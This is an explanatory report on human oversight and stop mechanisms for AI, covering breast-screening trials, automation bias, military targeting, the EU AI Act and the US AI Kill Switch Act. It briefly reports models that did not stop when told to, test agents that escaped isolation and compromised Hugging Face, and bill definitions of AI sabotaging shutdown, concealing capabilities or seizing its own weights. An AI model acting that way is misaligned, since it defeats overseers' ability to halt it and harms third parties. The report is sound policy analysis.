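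Outsiders can't tell how small that subset is or how often the referrals turn out to be justified. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 company reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation. It gives no figure for the people OpenAI reported to the police over threats of violence, although O'Leary had told Canada that the company would work on transparency about such reports. Without the number of referrals and some record of what the police found, neither side can show that the present threshold is too high or too low.

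### Users who may be children

Parental alerts work only if a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts, and ChatGPT's stricter settings for minors work only if OpenAI knows which users are minors. In January 2026 the company began rolling out age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the times of day when the person is active. Adults misclassified as teenagers can prove their age, but teenagers misclassified as adults lose the extra protection and have no reason to correct the mistake.

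Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging in part that it collected children's data without taking proper steps to find out whether users were children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also say the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ contributed to a false impression of safety.

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, went further in November 2025 and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. The ban removes the danger for teenagers who comply, but others can lie about their age or move to a service with weaker safeguards. A fall in the number of teenagers on Character.AI therefore wouldn't mean that fewer were being harmed.

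California now requires some of these safeguards under SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referral to crisis services. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. There is still no good public evidence that the law, age prediction or Character.AI's restriction has reduced self-harm.

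Starting in July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The reports won't show whether those users received help. By OpenAI's count, Adam Raine's conversations would have added more than 100 referrals to the total.

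## People who check uncertain outputs: breast screening and military targeting

OpenAI's reviewers read only the conversations that software flags as dangerous. Other organisations use deferral, in which an AI system gives each answer a confidence score, decides the cases that score above a threshold, and passes the rest to a person. This saves people's time and, if the score is reliable, directs their attention to the cases where they can correct the most mistakes.

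### Dividing a thousand cases

Suppose a hospital's doctors would get 40 of 1,000 scans wrong if they assessed them all. The hospital instead lets an AI system decide the 700 scans the AI is surest of, and doctors assess the 300 harder ones. If the AI errs on 1% of its scans and the doctors err on 6% of theirs, the total falls to 25 errors. If the AI errs on 4% instead, the total rises to 46, which is more than the doctors would make alone.

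| | Errors on the 700 "sure" scans | Errors on the 300 harder scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors read everything | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| AI errs on 1% of its share | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| AI errs on 4% of its share | 28 | 18 | 46 |

The first row assumes that doctors make the same 18 errors on the harder scans whether or not the AI reads the rest. Doctors make the other 22 errors on the remaining 700 scans, a rate of about 3.1%, so deferral helps only if the AI's error rate on those scans is lower. This is possible even if the AI is less accurate than doctors overall.

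The doctors' error rate may change too, because they now see only difficult scans. If that tires them enough to raise their error rate from 6% to 11%, they make 33 errors, and the total is back at 40 even with the better AI.

The two versions of the AI differ in calibration. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 99 of every 100 answers it gives with 99% confidence are correct. If both versions report 99% confidence on the 700 scans, the first is calibrated and the second, which is right only 96% of the time, is overconfident.

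The doctors wouldn't notice this overconfidence, because all the extra mistakes are in scans they never see. To detect it, the hospital could have them read 100 randomly chosen "sure" scans. If they recognised every mistake, they would find three or more about 77% of the time with the overconfident AI and about 8% of the time with the calibrated one.

Ideally, a case goes to a person when that person is more likely than the AI to be right. Even a calibrated score shows only how likely the AI is to be right, and some scans that are hard for the AI are just as hard for a doctor.

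### The Swedish screening trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could pick out the scans that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or to the usual two readers.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI, a commercial product called Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. This was only partial deferral, because a radiologist looked at every scan and made the final decision. The AI also sorted scans by cancer risk, which isn't quite the same as its uncertainty.

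Readers could see the AI's score from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious spots. The software hid these marks until the reader turned them on, and readers were told to finish their own reading first. For roughly the top 1% of scores, they were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later counted the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

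| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| False alarms (recalled women without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI support found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) while doing 44% fewer readings. The number of false alarms was almost the same.

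If the AI had often sent cancers to a single reader who then missed them, many would have appeared later as interval cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading if the upper limit of that range was less than 20% higher. AI-supported reading met this criterion, but the trial didn't show that it prevents interval cancers.

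It is harder to judge how much the 76 extra cancers matter. Based on the rates, the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, though finding them earlier can make treatment easier if they are dangerous. Some might never have caused illness. Detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis, and treating them does only harm. The least aggressive early cancers did not increase, with three in each group. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

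The radiologists used their own judgment when checking the AI's findings. Transpara gave 655 scans its highest rating, and radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women concerned. Recalling all of them would have brought back about 400 more women for tests. As a fallback, the 0.7% of scans that the AI failed to score got the standard reading.

Letting the AI assess some scans alone saves more work but removes this check. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, includes a 2023 study by Dahlblom in which the AI decided which scans went to human readers. This approach detected about 5% fewer cancers than ordinary double reading (8.19 per 1,000 women compared with 8.60) and led to about a fifth fewer recalls (a rate of 2.81% compared with 3.60%).

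### Other hospitals and other scanners

MASAI tested one version of one AI product on images from one make of scanner. Its 16 radiologists were mostly very experienced, and they worked in a programme that recalls few women by international standards. Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other settings. Even at these sites, only 7.2% of scans scored 10, although the developer had set the AI's scale so that about a tenth would.

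The scanner can make a much bigger difference. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a different commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms that radiologists had already read. They looked for the single threshold that worked best across three makes of scanner and simulated the AI making the decisions alone.

| Scanner | Scans the AI flagged | Cancers found by radiologists | Of these, missed by the AI |
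|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 62 | 2 |
| GE | 22.7% | 20 | 2 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 33 | 12 |

The AI gave cancers on the Philips scanner a median score of 28 out of 100, compared with about 75 on the other two scanners. Even when each scanner had its own threshold, the AI missed 8 of the 33 cancers on the Philips. Blum and colleagues concluded that some hospitals may need to stop using AI on particular scanners. If a hospital used such an AI to decide which scans need only one reader, women whose cancers scored too low would lose their second reader, and the first might see a falsely reassuring score.

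The meaning of a score can also change over time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography AI at 12 London sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The researchers had set its threshold using scans from 2016. In 2023, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at another, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked cancers above healthy scans about as well as before, but a given score no longer meant the same thing. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

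A software update can have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with the newer version 2.1. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. A hospital that copied MASAI's rules but used version 2.1 would be running a somewhat different system.

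As a precaution, a developer can set the AI's threshold separately for each screening centre. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer did this using 10,000 earlier cases from each British centre. A hospital can also run the AI first without letting its results affect care, as Kelly and colleagues did, and repeat this check after changing a scanner or updating the software. The hospital will notice within weeks if the AI flags too many scans. Missed cancers take much longer to detect, because 10,000 women may have only about 50 cancers, and some of those missed won't appear for years.

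Doctors can't easily do this monitoring from the cases in front of them. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't see the overall pattern.

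### When the AI's advice is wrong

MASAI measured the overall effect of an AI that was usually helpful. Other researchers have measured automation bias directly by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

In a randomised trial published in 2026, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group suggestions without errors and inserted serious errors into the other group's suggestions for three of the six cases. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary by NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT and that the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The comparison includes doctors who never consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether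 the training helped, only that it didn't prevent the lower scores.

Sánchez cites larger drops in accuracy from two smaller experiments with mammograms. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82% to 46%.

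The other experiment, from 2026, tested how readers perform when the AI misses a cancer. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Seeing no prompt apparently led them to search less carefully or dismiss what they saw.

This is a particular concern for a system like MASAI's, in which a single reader already knows that the AI has given a scan a low score. The trial's designers wanted low scores to influence readers so that they would raise fewer false alarms. The interval cancer results suggest that this influence didn't cause serious harm overall, though some readers may have missed cancers they would otherwise have found.

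Both mammogram experiments included far more AI errors than a good system would make, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Doctors might be more careful in a real clinic. But they have little reason to stay alert when an AI is right 99 times in 100, and people who use software agents develop a similar approval fatigue. The size of the effect in routine care is unknown.

In an earlier experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

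Doctors also reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, specialists examined images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on complex written cases, but doctors who could consult it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those who couldn't. Simply teaching doctors to distrust AI would make this worse, so they need some way to tell when it is likely to be wrong.

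### Remedies that researchers have tested

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to provide this. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious errors. One group also received a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

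The traffic light works like a confidence score, showing doctors which recommendations to check most carefully, so it also needs to be calibrated. If all three models make the same mistake, the light will be green on a wrong recommendation, and doctors may trust that recommendation more than they would have without the light. The trial also tested the two parts together, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

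Another approach is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of this research, reports that this approach reduces excessive reliance on AI. MASAI similarly hid the AI's marks until readers had finished, but it didn't compare this with showing the marks immediately. The drawback is that a doctor who has to reach a full diagnosis first saves little time by using AI.

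Explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong answer, but they help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. A circle around a suspicious spot on a mammogram is easy to check because the radiologist can look at the spot. A fluent paragraph defending a rare diagnosis is much harder to check because doing so may require nearly all the reasoning needed to make the diagnosis.

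Effort also affects whether people correct the errors they could catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-labelled material. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. If hospital software accepts the AI's answer with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it, staff are therefore likely to accept more answers, whatever their quality.

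Warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested 175 students who pretended to be doctors diagnosing an invented disease. Telling them that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to pick up its bias. The students judged the colours of simple patterns, so the result may not apply to experienced doctors with patients waiting.

None of these remedies helps if people lose the skill to check. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. A few months after its introduction, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. Other changes over those months could explain some of the drop, but a hospital that relies on doctors as a fallback should check now and then that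 they can still work without AI.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that put a person in charge of decisions made with government algorithms. Some banned fully automated decisions, some stressed that staff could overrule the algorithm, and some required the person's involvement to be "meaningful". Green identified two flaws. First, the policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests they often can't. Second, the promise of a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and shifts the blame to front-line staff when something goes wrong.

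Green would therefore require agencies, before they use an algorithm, to justify using it at all, show evidence that their staff can oversee it as planned, and submit the case for public review.

MASAI is the best evidence against Green's first point. Its radiologists rejected most of the AI's highest-rated findings, kept false alarms almost unchanged, and found more cancers than two readers without AI. People can evidently oversee an algorithm well under some conditions. These radiologists had long training in the same task and could examine the evidence themselves. They also had time, because the AI had reduced the total number of readings.

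An imperfect check may be better than none. A reviewer who catches only one serious error in seven still prevents some harm, and removing that reviewer wouldn't make the algorithm more accurate. Green's second point weakens this argument, because the agency might never have adopted the algorithm without the promise of review.

The reply limits Green's conclusion without overturning it. The Swedish researchers tested people and AI together on more than 100,000 women, which is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce. A benefits office that has run no such test can't assume its caseworkers will do as well as Swedish radiologists. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, but as Sánchez points out, a reviewer can satisfy such a rule by countersigning recommendations without examining them.

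Sánchez suggests tracking how often reviewers reject a recommendation, but, as with Claude Code's permission requests, a low rate doesn't prove that they are careless. Occasionally inserting known errors, as the experiments did, would be more informative, though a hospital would have to make sure that none of them affected a patient's care.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

Radiologists judge a recent mammogram of the woman being screened, whereas officers who approve military targets may have to rely on information that is years old.

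Maven is a targeting system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and suggests targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. On that first day, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Death counts differ, but about 120 of the dead were children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

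The causes are less certain. The Pentagon began an inquiry in March but had not released its findings by late October. Press accounts rely largely on officials who described the inquiry to reporters. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline is overstated, since the Pentagon had published no such conclusion. Officials also said that the military ignored warnings, according to Newsweek. EconoTimes reports Bloomberg's finding that Maven had recommended the site as a target. It also quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes that a person made the final decision.

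Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one.

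Even if a person did approve the strike, that approval may have added little protection. Suppose, in an invented example, that a satellite photographed a barracks in 2015 and the building has since become a school. An AI that is 99% sure the photograph shows a barracks is correct about the photograph. Even a careful, independent officer who studies the same photograph will agree. The confidence score measures only how well the AI can interpret the image, so it can't show that the image is out of date. To find the mistake, the officer needs new information, such as a recent photograph or a report from someone who knows the town.

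Getting that information takes time. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Officers may have approved many of them before the war began, so this isn't necessarily how long they spent on each. But spending an hour rechecking each target would take 1,000 hours, or an eight-hour shift for 125 analysts. If an officer has neither the analysts nor a recent image, the only safe response is to withhold approval, which is difficult when commanders want to strike quickly.

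A better safeguard would act before a target reaches the officer. The software could show the date of every piece of evidence and block any target that lacks a recent image. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Whether these checks would catch another error like the one at Minab depends on their data, because a second AI given the same old photograph will make the same mistake.

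## Laws that require a way to stop AI

The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee civilian systems it classes as high-risk be able to overrule and halt them. These systems include software for hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. The Act doesn't cover military targeting. Article 14 sets out what the provider, the company that supplies the system, must make possible, and Article 26 the duties of the deployer.

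### What an overseer must be able to do

Suppose a supermarket buys software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. The supplier must design the software so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, including when someone misuses it in a way the supplier could reasonably foresee. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five abilities that these people need.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | In the supermarket |
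|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves oddly | A recruiter knows that the supplier tested it on shop staff but not on managers |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | The recruiter remembers that a high score may be wrong |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows whether 70 is a rank or a probability |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter interviews someone who scored 20 |
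| 4(e) | Intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure | The recruiter halts all scoring |

The supplier can build these abilities into the software where technically feasible, leave them to procedures that the supermarket carries out, or do both. Overseers need them only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a supplier could argue that a manual and a training course cover most of the list. The trial of doctors using ChatGPT showed that a course alone may not prevent automation bias.

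Clause 4(e) also requires that the system halt in a "safe state", a term the Act doesn't define. If a recruiter stops the software after it has scored 300 of 500 applicants, a separate program may still email a rejection that night to everyone who scored below 50. A safe state here would mean holding every rejection until a person had looked at it, and someone would also have to read the 200 unscored applications.

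Deployers of systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, must also have at least two competent people each confirm a match before acting on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate.

### The duty to suspend, and when it begins

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the supermarket must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who notices a problem but needs permission from head office to halt the software may lack the necessary authority.

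The supermarket must suspend the software if it has reason to think, even without proof, that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also promptly inform the supplier and the national authority. For example, if recruiters notice that parents returning to work get unusually low scores, the supermarket may have to stop using the software before anyone knows the cause.

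But the supermarket decides for itself whether it has reason to worry, and stopping costs it money. Perez points out that the supplier writes the instructions, and that the Act gives deployers no independent way to find the risks that remain when they follow those instructions.

The suspension also covers only the supermarket's own use. Suppose 40 other firms run the same software and each screens 100 applicants a day. If the national authority finds that the software breaks the Act, it can order the supplier to correct, withdraw or recall it, but may give the supplier up to 15 working days to comply. In that time the other firms could screen 60,000 people. Nobody involved has to confirm that the software has stopped running.

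Article 26 sets a much stricter stopping requirement for police who use AI to search recorded images for a particular suspect. They usually need approval from a judge or another authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data. This requirement works better because someone outside the organisation makes the decision by a fixed deadline.

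Neither article applies yet. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, and many guides still give it. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the Digital Omnibus on AI) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same two dates for the deployer's duties. Most of the Act's other rules did start to apply in August 2026.

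Some systems may escape the requirements for longer. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a supplier who has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the starting date can keep selling that model without new obligations unless the supplier significantly changes the design. Hiring software that goes on sale in November 2027 might therefore never need a stop button. AI in industrial machinery will follow separate rules, which the European Commission has until August 2028 to adopt.

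The European Commission can already require the developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power concerns whether the model is on the market, so it isn't designed to stop an individual agent while it is causing damage.

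### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, no general AI law lets officials halt a running system. On July 23, 2026, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a bill to change this, H.R. 9917, with Republican Nathaniel Moran as cosponsor. It has not become law. The draft from Lieu's office, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply to AI systems whose developers used more than $100 million worth of computing power at market cloud prices. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others, for example through a website or programming interface, and that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

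These thresholds measure size rather than danger. As computing gets cheaper, an equally capable model could fall below the $100 million threshold. The Secretary of Homeland Security would therefore have to update the definitions every year and take the systems' capabilities into account. The revenue test is also ambiguous. If it applies to each model separately, a powerful model released this year would be exempt because it had no revenue last year.

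Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider requiring milder measures when there is credible evidence of risk. These could include slowing the system, restricting its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a stop might disrupt critical infrastructure.

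The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
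- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires harm. This would let officials act before people were hurt, but it could also turn minor failures into federal incidents. Models in the ShutdownMod experiments didn't always stop when told to. If a company's agents received 100,000 stop requests a day and failed to obey only 0.1% of them, the company would have 100 possible incidents to examine daily, and 15 days to report each one that qualified. Lawyers could argue over whether an agent that picks the wrong command has "interfered" with a shutdown.

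An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or technical data. This improves on the EU's rules, which do not require anyone to check that a system ordered to stop has done so.

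The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Letting an order stand during an appeal makes sense in an emergency, because a company could otherwise keep a dangerous system running by filing a petition. But a mistaken order could keep a service offline for a week before the company got an answer, and probably much longer before a court ruled.

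Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, it would be about 18% of daily revenue. A very large company might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to shut down its main product, although the department could also ask the Attorney General to sue.

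The draft sets no conditions for restarting. It also wouldn't clearly have authorised the order that led to the withdrawal of Fable 5, because a way past a model's filters isn't by itself one of the four kinds of incident.

### When a test escapes

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment during an internal test of its models' hacking abilities, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and shut it down, but didn't know where it had come from. Four days later, OpenAI established that its own agents were responsible.

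Lieu's draft dates from July 13, and OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21, so the draft can't have been a response to the disclosure. The breach is still a useful test of the bill, because the agents' behaviour looks like a loss of control but the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing".

Whether the exclusion would apply depends on where the test ended. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. On that reading, the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its agents were still in a structured test that had gone badly wrong.

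Congress has good reason to exclude tests. Developers deliberately provoke models into sabotage and concealment to find out what they will do. If every failure counted as a federal incident, developers would have a reason to test less. The bill could exclude only events that stay inside the controlled environment. Developers could study sabotage freely but would have to report a test that reached someone else's computers.

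Even with this change, an emergency order would have come too late to stop the intrusion. Hugging Face had already ended it, and officials wouldn't have known for four days which company the order should go to. The bill would have been more useful afterwards, when officials could have required OpenAI to preserve the evidence and limit further tests.

### From one account to a data centre

The intrusion ended because its target blocked it. Blocking is one of many actions that people call a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from the Washington research centre CSET, sorts these actions by the level at which they take effect. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has the technical means to act and may not be the company that developed the AI. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one internet address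 or disconnect many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

The table below combines their examples with the bill's account-level stop and Perez's list of places to halt an agent.

| What someone switches off | Who can usually do it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| One user's account | The company running the model | The same person may open another account |
| An agent's access to one tool | The deployer | The agent may try another tool |
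| The server running the agent's program | The deployer or a cloud company | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The company running the model | The agent's program and any requests it has already sent |
| The chips underneath | The chips' owner, or a regulator if the law allowed it | Copies of the model on other chips |
| Power to a data centre | The data centre or electricity company | Copies elsewhere, and everything the agent has already done |

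Actions lower in the table tend to affect more people who have nothing to do with the incident. Cutting the power to a data centre to stop a rogue agent could also take a hospital's records offline, and might destroy the logs that investigators need. The narrowest action isn't always enough, though. Blocking an account works against a person misusing a commercial model, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several companies to act together.

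For this reason, Feldgoise and colleagues argue that officials have to match the stop to the incident. They need to know the incident's source, the least disruptive action that would end it, who can take that action and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. In the Hugging Face case, finding the source took four days.

A law that requires "a kill switch" without naming a level could let a company choose the easiest level. Perez found no law in force that requires a way to halt an AI system at the server running an agent, the chips or the power supply. Lieu's bill is more specific than most because it lists several actions, but it doesn't set an order for them.

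### Objections to emergency orders

California is also considering a kill switch. Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on September 18, 2026, and five days later named four experts to advise on it. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), the proposals include requiring developers of the most advanced models to build an emergency shutoff and placing independent inspectors inside the companies to check their safety tests.

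Requiring a company to build a shutoff is less controversial than letting officials use it. An official might act on weak evidence, punish a company for political reasons, or cut off a service that people depend on. A state's order could also affect users outside the state if the company can't separate its customers by location.

A dispute over oil drilling illustrates these objections. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. A federal judge blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed the contempt finding because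 the ruling had covered only the first order.

So the drilling companies won in court but still couldn't drill. According to one legal study that Perez cites, the Gulf coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An order to halt all of a developer's models because one had misbehaved would invite the same criticism. Even if a court cancelled the order within weeks, customers might have moved to a competitor and not come back.

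Aviation has a better precedent. In March 2019, three days after the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the model before anyone had established the cause. It let aircraft already in the air continue to their nearest planned landing. Other major regulators had already grounded the plane, so the agency arguably acted late. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after listing the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

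Officials had little proof when they grounded the 737 MAX, but they could justify it because hundreds of people had died and another crash might have followed within days. Boeing also knew it could end the ban by showing it had fixed the problem. Emergency powers over AI would be easier to defend if the law included a similar route back into service. However, the aviation agency had decades of expertise and its own certification system for aircraft. No regulator has anything comparable for AI models, so officials might struggle to decide whether a developer's fix had worked.

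### How often people stop a harmful system

To find out what happens without such powers, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents from 2003 onwards. He set aside 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

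Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these cases, or about 80%. In the other 241, companies and other private institutions made 76 of the stops, government agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms and cloud providers 34. Technical devices inside the system made only 32. Most stops were therefore decisions by organisations. In 2016, for example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay a day after launch because it was producing racist posts.

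These figures depend on what counts as a stop. After a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping centre, it resumed its patrol, and the centre took its robots out of service within days. Perez does not count this as a stop, because the withdrawal came after the harm was complete. But he does count Uber's suspension of its driverless tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018. That harm was also complete, so it is unclear how the two cases differ.

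The models classified the 972 incidents without a stop by whether one had been possible. They classified none as impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, either the legal authority to require a stop or the technical means to carry one out was missing.

| | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
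| All 632 incidents | 506 | 126 | 80% |
| **By type of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By type of system** | | | |
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, is a typical example of a legal gap. Courts could have stopped using it, but no institution was responsible for reviewing it and withdrawing it if it proved inaccurate or biased. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 exposed a technical gap. The car's Autopilot didn't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky, and no law could have supplied the ability to detect the danger in time.

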